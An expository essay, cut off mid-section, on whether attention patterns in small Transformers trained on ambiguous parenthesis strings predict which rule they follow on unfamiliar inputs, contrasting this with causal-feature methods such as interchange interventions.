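# Can attention patterns predict how Transformers generalise to unfamiliar inputs?

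## Attention, unfamiliar inputs and training data that fits two rules

The Transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in small experiments, single symbols) and produces an output such as the next word or a yes-or-no label. Components called attention heads compute weights that determine how much each position in the sequence draws on information from the others. Researchers can read these weights directly, and they often look meaningful, so researchers may treat them as evidence of how a model works.

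Developers normally test a trained model on new examples of the same kind as its training data. A good score does not show which rule the model has learned, because several rules may fit the training data equally well, and two models that agree on every familiar input may give different outputs on an unfamiliar one. Researchers disagree about whether a model's attention patterns on familiar inputs can predict which rule it will follow on unfamiliar ones. Some have used these patterns to make such predictions successfully. Others expect better predictions from internal features whose effect on the output has been tested by intervention, and sceptics consider attention too loosely tied to behaviour to support any prediction.

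### How an attention head computes its weights

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first moves information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that attention is the only component that takes in information from other tokens. So if a model's output for a string depends on how the symbols are arranged, attention must have carried that information to the position where the model produces its output.

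A head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices and so obtains three new vectors. The query represents the token as the one now gathering information, the key represents it as a candidate to draw on, and the value is what it contributes if another position does draw on it. For a token at position i and a candidate at position j, the head computes

score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √dₖ

Here the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and dₖ is the number of entries in a query or key. Vaswani and colleagues included the division because they suspected that long vectors would otherwise produce scores so large that the training signal nearly vanishes. A function called softmax then raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the sum of the values,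 each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose there are three tokens and dₖ is 4, so the dot products are divided by 2. The third token's query is (1, 1, 0, 0), and the three keys are (1, 1, 0, 3), (1, −1, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 1, 0). The dot products are 2, 0 and 4, which give scores of 1, 0 and 2. Raising e to these powers gives 2.72, 1 and 7.39. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head's output at the third position is (0.91, 0.76).

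Language models that read from left to right also apply a causal mask: a position may draw on itself and on earlier positions but never on later ones. In practice the network sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. The full set of weights for the example then forms a triangle. (The second row assumes that the second token scores both candidates equally.)

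| Position gathering information | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes each row of the attention matrix as a probability vector over the tokens that position reads from. Such a row is an attention pattern, the weights that one head at one position gives to that position and each earlier one. Training fixes the head's query, key and value matrices, but the head computes its patterns anew for every input, so a pattern observed on familiar strings may not hold on a new kind of string. The weights also don't include the tokens' value vectors, so a token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

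Each layer has several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs. The 2017 Transformer had eight heads per layer, and Vaswani and colleagues noted that different heads had learned different tasks, many apparently related to sentence structure. Language models usually have 12 to 96 layers or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained much smaller classifiers, with one to three layers and two or four heads per layer, to judge strings of parentheses. These models classify each string at a special token that marks its end. A head at that position can attend to every symbol, so Li and colleagues examine the attention patterns there.

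### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

In-distribution (ID) data are inputs drawn in the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data are inputs of a kind the training data left out. A sentence that nobody has written before is still ID if it is drawn from the same source as the training sentences. Developers usually generate a standard test set along with the training set, so it measures only ID performance.

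Whether an input counts as in-distribution (ID) depends on which of its properties one considers. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025) make this point about the distribution of parts and their combinations in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*. A command may be ID in vocabulary because all its words are familiar, yet have one of those words in a position where it never appeared in training.

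Researchers usually call coping with such cases systematic generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) traces the idea to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that the ability to understand some sentences is connected to the ability to understand certain others built from the same parts. Wold and colleagues tested it with commands such as "run twice and jump", which a network had to translate into a sequence of actions. They kept one verb out of one of the two clauses during training, then put it there in every test command. Ordinary networks, including Transformers, did better when the verbs appeared in the other clause at more equal rates during training. So the training data can strongly affect whether a network generalises in this way, even when nothing in the network's design favours it.

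Li and colleagues use the word more loosely, for a model that applies one rule consistently, whether or not a person would have wanted that rule. This sense is more useful when the training data fits two rules.

### Training data that fits two rules

Training data are ambiguous when two or more different rules fit them perfectly. Li and colleagues constructed such data from strings of opening and closing parentheses, which a model has to accept or reject. Write o(j) for the number of opening parentheses among the first j symbols of a string, and c(j) for the number of closing ones. For a string of n symbols the two rules are:

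- EQUAL-COUNT accepts the string if o(n) = c(n).
- NESTED accepts the string if o(n) = c(n) and, in addition, o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

The extra condition forbids closing a parenthesis that has not been opened. The running difference o(j) − c(j) shows which sequences each rule accepts.

| String | o(j) − c(j) after each symbol | EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept | training |
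| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | reject | reject | training |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | accept | reject | OOD test only |

Half of the training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither, so a model can score perfectly on them using either rule. The OOD strings come from shuffling equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and discarding any properly nested results. Every string that satisfies NESTED also satisfies EQUAL-COUNT, so no string satisfies only NESTED.

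A violation token is a position by which more parentheses have been closed than opened, such as the third symbol of `())(`. Every OOD string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is incorrectly nested, so it must contain at least one violation token. Violation tokens also occur throughout training, in strings like `()))`, but the unequal counts are enough to reject those strings. The model therefore never needs to use violation tokens during training, and researchers can check on ID strings whether its attention distinguishes them from other tokens anyway.

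Li and colleagues score the OOD test by the NESTED rule, so a model that rejects every string gets 100% and one that accepts every string gets 0%. This choice is a convention, since EQUAL-COUNT fits the training data just as well. A third rule, which accepts a string if the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opening parenthesis, also fits all the training data, because every properly nested string begins that way. It accepts `())(` and rejects `)()(`. An intermediate score could therefore come from a model that consistently follows a rule like this one or from a model that follows no consistent rule.

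### Same training score, different behaviour

When the training data do not settle which rule a model learns, the random numbers used in training can determine it. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) gave strong evidence of this. McCoy and colleagues took BERT, a Transformer already trained on a large body of text, and trained it further (fine-tuned it) in 100 separate runs on a dataset called MNLI. Each MNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or neither. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. Both depend on the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator.

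On ID examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. For the OOD test, McCoy and colleagues used HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs on which shallow shortcuts fail. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of the same words, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples that swap the subject and object like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%, while guessing would give 50%. Across the whole category of examples on which the word-overlap shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

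The models were reasonably consistent on the five other main categories of HANS, though on two of these they were consistently bad. So the seed mattered a great deal for some kinds of unfamiliar input and not much for others. McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can stop at many points that fit the training data equally well, and that chance determines which one a model reaches. Later work fits this explanation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports Juneja and colleagues' finding that the models that handled word overlap relatively well and the models that relied on the shortcut occupy separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of low training error.

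Similar variation had appeared earlier in artificial tasks. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment that trained 100 copies each of six types of network on data ambiguous between two generalisations. Some copies of a given type strongly preferred one generalisation, while others strongly preferred the opposite one. The BERT result showed similar variation after training on MNLI, which nobody had designed to be ambiguous.

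ID scores sometimes predict OOD scores. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models, mostly on image tasks, and found that those with higher ID accuracy also tended to have higher OOD accuracy, often in a strikingly regular way. This is compatible with the BERT finding because Miller and colleagues studied models of differing quality, whereas the 100 BERTs' ID scores were all within 1.2 percentage points of each other, too close to predict much. The parenthesis classifiers all exceed 99% on ID strings, so their ID scores are useless for telling them apart.

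More recent studies of seeds have mixed results. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 training runs of small language models and reports highly consistent training dynamics, apart from some outlier runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much predicted word probabilities differ between seeds. The predictions of larger models became more similar again late in training, but those of smaller models never did. In fine-tuning, seeds still affect ordinary benchmark scores. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 3.6 points (a variance of 12.83) over five seeds on the reasoning task COPA. None of these measures specifically tests cases where two rules disagree, and the BERT models also looked consistent until researchers tested them on such cases.

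This is the reason for working with a model population, a set of models trained separately with different seeds or settings and compared statistically. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that unless researchers systematically study the variation between models, they cannot know whether they are describing a general phenomenon or an accident of one training run. An attention pattern found in a single model that follows NESTED might be such an accident.

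### What to predict, and how to score the prediction

"Predicting OOD behaviour" covers at least three different tasks. Li and colleagues predict which rule a model follows. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, predict how a group of models ranks by accuracy on a shifted test set. They ranked 48 image classifiers by a measure of internal structure, and this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by OOD accuracy, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predict whether a model gets a particular input right. For example, they ask a model whether an item's price lies within a certain range, but replace the dollar sign with a lira sign.

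If a model strictly follows a known rule, that rule determines its answer to every string and hence its accuracy. But predicting a model's accuracy or errors does not necessarily identify its rule. An accuracy of 50% on the OOD parenthesis strings could come from a rule about the first symbol or from near-random guessing. A method that predicts which inputs a model will get wrong may only be detecting difficult inputs, which does not show which rule the model has learned. Predicting rules or rankings also means comparing models with one another, while predicting single answers can be done within one model, so success rates from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable.

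A feature correlates with a behaviour across a population of models if models with the feature are more likely to show the behaviour. The feature need not cause the behaviour in any of them, because a third factor, called a confound, can influence both. For example, deeper networks might be more likely to develop a certain attention pattern and also, for unrelated reasons, more likely to follow NESTED.

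Ablation tests whether part of a single model causally affects its answers. The experimenter disables or flattens that part, for example by making an attention head weight all available positions equally, and compares the answers before and after. If the model then follows the rule less often, the part was supporting the rule, and if it follows the rule more often, the part was working against it.

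Suppose 40 of 100 models follow NESTED, and a predictor flags 30 models as NESTED, 27 of them correctly. The base rate is the share of all models that follow NESTED, here 40%. Precision is the share of flagged models that follow NESTED, 27 out of 30, or 0.90. Recall is the share of models following NESTED that the predictor flags, 27 out of 40, or 0.68. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 5 models in 100 followed NESTED, a predictor with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms would have a precision of about 0.42.

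AUROC does not depend on the base rate. It is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The invented predictor has an AUROC of 0.81 at either base rate.

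## The case for prediction: attention patterns in 270 parenthesis classifiers

The parenthesis classifiers provide the best evidence that attention patterns can predict behaviour. Li and colleagues trained 270 of them on the ambiguous strings, then used their attention on ID strings to predict which would follow NESTED on OOD strings. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a certain kind of attention head followed NESTED. About a third of the models that followed NESTED lacked such a head, so its presence is much stronger evidence than its absence.

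The work has gone through three versions. The workshop paper *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, December 2024) reported that observing attention in small Transformers was enough to predict their OOD behaviour on a parenthesis task. It presented this as a challenge to the view that only causal interventions can explain what a model does. The same five researchers posted a preprint under the current title on 8 July 2025. The latest version, from 2026, has Tian Qin as a sixth author. It adds a second task, in which small language models turn English statements into questions, and tests how well the forecasts work on held-out models.

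### Strings, settings and seeds

Li and colleagues first drew each string's length as if counting the tails in 40 tosses of a fair coin, so most strings have around 20 symbols and none has more than 40. For a string that both rules reject, they chose every symbol at random and started again if the string had as many opening as closing parentheses. For a string that both rules accept, they used an algorithm that gives every properly nested string of the chosen length the same chance. They never used a string twice, which makes the strings somewhat longer on average because the short ones run out. For example, only 42 properly nested strings of ten symbols exist.

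Each model went through the training set of 200,000 strings five times, in a different order each time. Li and colleagues had to discard few shuffles for being properly nested when they made the OOD strings, because only one in 11 shuffles of ten opening and ten closing parentheses is properly nested.

Li and colleagues trained 15 models for each of 18 combinations of depth (one to three layers), heads per layer (two or four) and weight decay (0, 0.001 or 0.01), which gives 270 models, 90 at each depth. Weight decay pulls a model's weights towards zero during training and so tends to remove parts the model does not need. The 15 models for each combination used every pairing of five seeds for the initial weights with three seeds for the order of the training strings.

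The 270 classifiers are more varied than McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERTs. This variety means there are more differences to predict, but it also makes depth and weight decay possible confounds.

### What the models did with unfamiliar strings

OOD accuracy, scored by the NESTED rule, has two peaks across the models. The larger is near 0%, where models accept every string because it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the smaller is around 90%. Accuracy also differed greatly with depth.

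| Layers | Models | OOD accuracy of exactly 0% | OOD accuracy of at least 90% | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | EQUAL-COUNT |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | close to NESTED |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | widely spread |

The one-layer models clustered around two rules. Most followed EQUAL-COUNT, and 12 classified OOD strings by their first symbol, which gave them an accuracy of about 55%. Two-layer models mostly came close to NESTED, and only 2% of them scored below 20%. Three-layer models varied widely. The largest group, 20 models, followed EQUAL-COUNT, while others were close to NESTED or in between. The number of heads per layer made no significant difference at any depth.

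To find out whether models in the middle of the range follow a consistent rule, Li and colleagues also compared how the models classified each string. They used t-SNE, a method that draws a map on which models with similar classifications lie close together. The models that rely on the first symbol form a separate cluster, with nearly identical classifications. The other one-layer models differ mainly in how closely they follow EQUAL-COUNT or NESTED. The map also has a NESTED region, and in the held-out test Li and colleagues counted a model as following NESTED if it lay there.

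Li and colleagues needed a looser criterion like this because only three of the 270 models rejected every OOD string. EQUAL-COUNT was much easier to learn perfectly, and 66 models accepted every OOD string. So when they predict that a model will follow NESTED, they mean that it will reject most improperly nested strings but usually still accept some.

The seeds mattered too, as they had for the BERT models. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the training strings, could shift a model's final OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points, and neither clearly had more influence than the other. A developer who knew the exact architecture and training set could therefore still be badly wrong about how a particular model would classify `())(`.

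Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory as it goes. Every LSTM scored above 60% on the OOD strings, and none learned EQUAL-COUNT. The same training data thus led LSTMs towards one rule but did not consistently lead Transformers to any one rule. Attention patterns are interesting as predictors here only because Transformers vary so much.

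Models also take different amounts of training to settle on the two rules. Li and colleagues counted a model as settled on familiar strings once its accuracy stayed at 99% or better for practically all of its remaining training, and every Transformer reached that point within 900,000 strings. A model can settle on EQUAL-COUNT at the same time, but it often settles on NESTED long afterwards. Researchers call this delay structural grokking. The model has already mastered its training data and its accuracy on familiar strings hardly changes, but its treatment of unfamiliar strings is still moving towards the hierarchical rule.

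Early in training, models tend to reject OOD strings as if they had learned NESTED, but this rarely lasts. Li and colleagues think it happens because the rejected training strings are much more diverse than the accepted ones, so an untrained model's safest guess is to reject an odd-looking string. By the end of training, only 53% of the Transformers had settled at an OOD accuracy of at most 20% or at least 80%. Some of the rest were stable at intermediate accuracies, such as those that classify strings by their first symbol, but others might have changed with more training. The prediction therefore applies to a model's behaviour when training stopped.

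### Two kinds of head that track violations

A model that will follow NESTED might already treat violation tokens differently on ID strings, even though it does not need them to classify those strings. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that make this distinction.

They used the ID strings that contain both violation tokens and other parentheses. Accepted strings have no violation tokens, so the test includes only rejected ones. About 70% of random rejected strings of 20 symbols contain both groups. For each head, they compared the attention weights from the end marker to the two groups. A head counts as hierarchical if its attention separates the groups in a consistent way on at least 80% of these strings.

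A head can be consistent in two ways. A violation-detecting head gives more attention to the violation tokens, wherever they are. A sign-matching head favours whichever group the last parenthesis belongs to, so it attends to the violation tokens if the last parenthesis is one and to the other tokens if it is not. (The name refers to the sign of the running difference o(j) − c(j), which is negative at violation tokens.)

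In the string `()))`, the running difference between opening and closing parentheses is 1, 0, −1 and −2 after each successive symbol. The third and fourth symbols close parentheses that were never opened, making the difference negative, so they are violation tokens. A violation-detecting head favours them, with weights of perhaps 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 on the four symbols. A sign-matching head also favours them, because the last parenthesis is a violation token. Researchers who saw only strings like this one could not tell the two kinds of head apart.

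The string `())(((` starts with the same three symbols, so its third symbol is again a violation token. The remaining three symbols all open parentheses and raise the difference to 0, 1 and 2, so none of them is a violation token. A violation-detecting head still attends more to the third symbol, but a sign-matching head now attends more to the other five, because the last parenthesis is one of them.

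Both of those strings have unequal counts and could appear in training. In the OOD string `())(`, the difference after each symbol is 1, 0, −1 and 0. A violation-detecting head that followed the same pattern would again put most of its weight on the third symbol, with weights of perhaps 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. A sign-matching head would put most of its weight on the other three, with weights of perhaps 0.32, 0.32, 0.04 and 0.32, and very little on the third, which is the symbol that makes the string improperly nested.

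| String | o(j) − c(j) after each symbol | Violation tokens | A violation-detecting head favours | A sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` (ID) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| `())(((` (ID) | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| `())(` (OOD) | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 4 |

The ID data contain many strings of both kinds. Among random 20-symbol strings that qualify for the test, about 56% have more closing than opening parentheses, like `()))`, and 44% have more opening ones, like `())(((`. The two descriptions contradict each other on that 44%, so a head cannot reach the 80% threshold for both.

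On OOD strings the counts are always equal, so the running difference ends at 0 and the last parenthesis is never a violation token. If every head behaved the same way on OOD strings as on ID strings, sign-matching heads and violation-detecting heads would favour opposite groups on every OOD string. But Li and colleagues found that some heads match signs on ID strings and detect violations on OOD strings, so even a head that passes the test on familiar data can attend differently on unfamiliar data.

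### How well these heads predict the rule

The forecast is that a two- or three-layer model will follow NESTED if it has at least one hierarchical head, of either kind, on ID strings. Across the 180 models with two or three layers, Li and colleagues report a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.68.

Predicting NESTED for every one of these models would give a precision of at most 0.89, because at least 20 of them follow EQUAL-COUNT. Predictions based on the heads are more precise, by a margin that depends on how many other models also do not follow NESTED. Many two-layer models would have followed NESTED whatever their heads looked like, and for them depth alone gives a good forecast. The 2026 version separately tests whether the heads improve the forecast once depth and weight decay are known.

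Recall matters just as much to anyone using the forecast. If half of the 180 models follow NESTED, then at this precision and recall, about a quarter of the models without a hierarchical head would still follow it. If 70% do, that share rises to 44%. A developer who found no hierarchical head in a model would have some reason to expect a different rule, but not enough to rely on.

The misses show that a model can follow NESTED without the attention pattern that seems best suited to it. Some of these models may have a head that tracks violations on 75% of the strings and narrowly misses the threshold. Others may track violations from positions other than the end marker. A Transformer can also rely entirely on violation tokens to recognise proper nesting while every head spreads its attention evenly. In its first layer, each position averages over all the symbols so far, counting an opening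 parenthesis as 1 and a closing one as −1. A negative average means that the position is a violation token, and the feed-forward network can mark it. In the second layer, the end marker averages these marks, and any value above zero means that the string contains a violation.

The forecast is therefore also biased towards one way of implementing the rule, the one a person would most easily recognise in a picture of the attention weights. It misses models that follow NESTED by other means, unless they also happen to have a hierarchical head.

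Violation-detecting and sign-matching heads predict NESTED about equally well. Someone reasoning from the mechanism would probably have expected this of violation-detecting heads but doubted it of sign-matching heads, which turn attention away from the violation on a string like `())(`. Ablations later suggested that sign-matching heads work against the rule they predict.

### Why one-layer models have no such head

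None of the one-layer models has a hierarchical head. To separate violation tokens from the rest, a head must score a symbol based on what came before it. First-layer heads can't do this because a symbol's key in that layer depends only on the symbol and its position, as no head has yet moved information between positions.

The strings `())(((` and `(())))` both have six symbols, and the third symbol in each is a closing parenthesis. In `())(((` it is a violation token, with a running difference of −1. In `(())))` the running difference at that point is 1, and the violation tokens are the fifth and sixth symbols. A first-layer head computes the same key for the third symbol in both strings, and the same query at the end marker because the strings have the same length. The third symbol therefore gets the same score in both, so the head can't favour it only where it is a violation token.

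A second layer makes this possible, because the first layer can gather the counts up to each position and a second-layer head can use them to compute its scores. A hierarchical head is thus a sign that an earlier layer has computed where the violations are. This is a plausible reason for the correlation with NESTED, because a model that has computed the information the rule requires is more likely to use it. It would also explain why sign-matching heads are as predictive as violation-detecting ones, since both kinds need the same information.

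One-layer models have no hierarchical heads and mostly follow EQUAL-COUNT. This fits the forecast but adds little support to it, because having only one layer prevents a model from having the head and may independently prevent it from learning NESTED. The precision and recall for the 180 deeper models are therefore more informative than any figure for the whole population.

### Forecasting as a test of understanding

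Researchers who study the inside of neural networks usually test an explanation by intervening on the network, for instance with an ablation. Li and colleagues propose testing whether researchers can use what they observe inside an intact model to predict its response to inputs they have not yet tried. They argue that a successful prediction is an achievement in itself, whether or not the features behind it cause the behaviour.

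Li and colleagues describe their position as instrumentalist and cite the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Instrumentalists regard a scientific theory as a tool for organising and predicting observations, which can be useful without correctly describing anything unobserved. When Li and colleagues call a model hierarchical, the hierarchy is part of their own theory of the model. They consider it justified if they can infer it from traces such as attention patterns and it leads to correct predictions, even if no one can identify the component that contains it.

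Li and colleagues also aim to explain models at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level. Marr distinguished what a system computes and why (the computational level), the representations and steps it uses (the algorithmic level), and the physical machinery that carries them out (the implementation level). A person can understand a sorting procedure without knowing anything about the chip it runs on. Li and colleagues argue that researchers can likewise learn which rule a model follows without knowing what each head contributes.

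Marr's scheme may support a more modest claim than this one. As Li and colleagues use them, NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT are defined by which strings they accept. One model could check nesting by counting from left to right, another from right to left, and a third by averaging marks as described above, and all three would give the same answers. A forecast that models will follow NESTED therefore describes what they compute, Marr's computational level, but not which algorithm they use.

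The comparison with genetics is easier to apply. Li and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found that redheads are more sensitive to pain from heat and less responsive to the local anaesthetic lidocaine. An anaesthetist can use hair colour as a warning sign, even though dyeing the hair would not change the patient's response. Hair colour is useful because it reflects genes that also influence pain. Similarly, an attention pattern could be a visible sign of something else in the model that leads it to follow NESTED.

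Li and colleagues cite a finding from genetics that editing a genome with CRISPR–Cas9 can trigger the cell's response to DNA damage. A biologist who edits a gene and sees the cell change may therefore be seeing an effect of the cut rather than of the gene. Similarly, disabling a head puts a model in a state that never occurred in training, and some of the effects may come from that disruption. Forecasting avoids this problem because it does not alter the model.

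Two position papers from 2026 call for interpretability researchers to make predictions of this kind. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and call prediction "the strongest form of evaluation". They reason that ordinary evaluations summarise what a model has already done, while a scientific prediction can show that the researchers' understanding is wrong.

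Lee and colleagues illustrate the point with a model that translates English into Spanish. English leaves the gender of "the doctor" open, but Spanish requires a choice, and the model uses the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron that leads the model to choose the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it might respond to men, in which case the model expresses a gender the sentence has already made clear. Both readings fit every training sentence and differ only in their predictions for new kinds of sentence, such as one about a man who is not a doctor. As in the parenthesis problem, the training data are ambiguous, but here the explanation is ambiguous too. Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers should use OOD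 predictions to choose between such readings before acting on either.

Biderman and colleagues make a similar demand of AI research in general. They give the example of Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar spur almost 30 centimetres long and predicted that a moth there must have a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Others found the moth more than four decades later. Biderman and colleagues want researchers who explain neural networks to risk being wrong in the same way. They argue that researchers who have found a real mechanism should be able to predict how the model will behave when a controlled change to the data keeps the mechanism but breaks competing shortcuts. They cite the parenthesis study as one that confirmed a link between attention patterns and behaviour by training hundreds of models.

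These papers are not independent endorsements of the study. Naomi Saphra is an author of both the parenthesis study and Biderman and colleagues' paper, Lee and colleagues thank Saphra for detailed comments, and Fazl Barez is an author of both position papers. The philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) offer more distant support in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They consider the usual internal methods too fragile for finding beliefs, desires or intentions inside language models, and want to ground such interpretations in behaviour.

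Lee and colleagues rate four families of interpretability methods against their three standards, and attention is the only one that fails all of them. They draw partly on an older criticism that attention heatmaps help researchers form intuitions but rarely produce falsifiable claims. That criticism is fair when someone looks at one model's attention weights and offers an explanation of them, but it applies much less to the parenthesis study. Li and colleagues defined a hierarchical head by a numerical threshold and tested a claim about 180 models. They could have found that models with such heads were no more likely than others to follow NESTED. Their result is a counterexample to the predictiveness rating, at least for small models and a single task.

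### What the forecast leaves unexplained

Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could predict a property of a model by fitting a curve to past training runs, without knowing what drives that property. They consider predictive success a necessary sign of understanding but not a sufficient one. Darwin's prediction was impressive because he had a reason for it. Something had to pollinate the orchid, and only an insect with a very long tongue could reach the nectar.

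The parenthesis forecast lies somewhere between the curve and the moth. Li and colleagues had a reason to look at violation tokens, because the NESTED rule depends on them, and did not just search thousands of features for one that happened to correlate. But sign-matching heads predict the rule just as well while attending to the wrong tokens, so the forecast can't work for them in the most obvious way, with the head finding violations and the model rejecting the string because of them.

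An instrumentalist can accept this. The remaining theory would be that some models compute where the violations are, that these models tend to follow NESTED, and that the computation leaves a trace in one head or another. This explains why an attention pattern on strings like `()))` should have any bearing on `())(`, but it is a causal explanation, in which a shared source inside the model, or in its training, produces both the pattern and the behaviour. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that looking for an algorithm in a model is essentially looking for causal mechanisms that people can understand. On that view, correlational methods can contribute to the search, though their results are on average less faithful than those of interventions. Li and colleagues can do without a causal role for the head itself, but it is harder to see how they could claim to have found an algorithm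 without making any causal claim.

Not knowing the mechanism also limits how far anyone can trust the forecast. Hair colour stops being a useful warning sign when a patient has dyed it, but only someone who knows why hair colour is informative would know to ask about dye. If a developer trained parenthesis classifiers with a new penalty on uneven attention, hierarchical heads might disappear while the models still followed NESTED. The figures of 0.96 and 0.68 describe one population of models that share their training data and differ in a few settings, so they don't show which changes to the training would break the link.

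A more practical objection is that Li and colleagues had to know both rules, and what distinguishes them, to set up the forecast. Anyone who knows that much can test whether the model accepts `())(`, which is quicker and more reliable than examining its heads. A forecast from attention would be valuable where developers can't specify beforehand which inputs would show the rule a model has learned. Li and colleagues have such cases in mind when they suggest that flagging possible edge cases could improve deployment decisions. But in those cases, developers wouldn't know which attention pattern to look for either.

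Lee and colleagues outline a possible solution, which is to inspect the model to decide what to test. In their hypothetical translation example, researchers who had never thought about gender bias might notice that the model's internal representations of gender and profession are entangled. They could then write test sentences in which a person's gender doesn't match the stereotype for their profession, and check whether the model translates them correctly. However, Lee and colleagues say that current methods still have trouble detecting misleading correlations of this kind.

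Forecasting tests on real language models have so far had discouraging results. For *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours of language models and ran experiments to see how edits to the prompt would change them. They then asked AI agents to predict the results. Agents with tools that read a model's internal activations predicted no better than agents that had only the transcript. The task differs in important ways from Li and colleagues', since it concerns the effects of particular edits rather than the choice between two rules. But it shows that an internal signal helps a forecaster only if it adds to what they could work out from the model's visible behaviour. The parenthesis study was designed so that visible behaviour would not help, because all 270 models behave almost identically on familiar strings.

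Even a correct forecast leaves out much of what a developer would want to know. Most models that follow NESTED do so imperfectly, and a two-layer model with 90% OOD accuracy accepts one improperly nested string in ten. A developer can't identify these edge cases from the presence of a hierarchical head, but could work out where the nesting check fails if they knew how the model performs it.

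## The case for causal features as the better predictors

A developer who knows how a model computes its answers can check whether it computes them the same way on an unfamiliar input. Huang and colleagues used this idea to predict which of a language model's answers are correct. Across ten ways of changing the prompts, their best predictor had a mean AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.72 for the best earlier method. They conclude that features that help cause a model's answers are more reliable predictors under such changes than features that are only correlated with them.

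A model's internal state contains many features that differ between right and wrong answers. Some determine the answer, while others may only reflect something about the prompt, such as how common its names are. A classifier trained to recognise right answers may use either kind, because both help on familiar prompts. When the prompts change, features that don't affect the answer are more likely than those that do to stop tracking whether it is right. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers should state their claims about a model's internals in causal terms, partly so that they can say when their conclusions will transfer.

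### Finding a variable inside a network

Researchers begin with a hypothesis about the network's algorithm, called a high-level causal model, which specifies a few variables and how each one determines the next. They then search for those variables inside the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

Huang and colleagues took their high-level models from earlier research. One of their tasks, indirect object identification, uses prompts such as "Anna and Tom were in the office. Anna decided to give a pen to". The correct continuation is the name that occurs only once. According to the high-level model, the network computes whether that name came first or second, a value called the position variable, and then outputs the name in that position. Here the position variable is "second", so the output is Tom.

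Researchers use interchange interventions to find where a network stores such a variable. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compares these to debugging. A programmer runs a program on two inputs, pauses both runs at the same point, copies one variable from the second run (the source) into the first (the base), and lets the first run continue. If its output changes to what the copied value should produce, the variable controls the output.

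Suppose the base prompt is "Maria and Peter were in the office. Peter decided to give a pen to". The right answer is Maria, so the position variable has the value "first". Copying in the value "second" from the prompt about Anna and Tom should make the model answer Peter. If it answered Tom, the copied part of the network would encode the name rather than its position.

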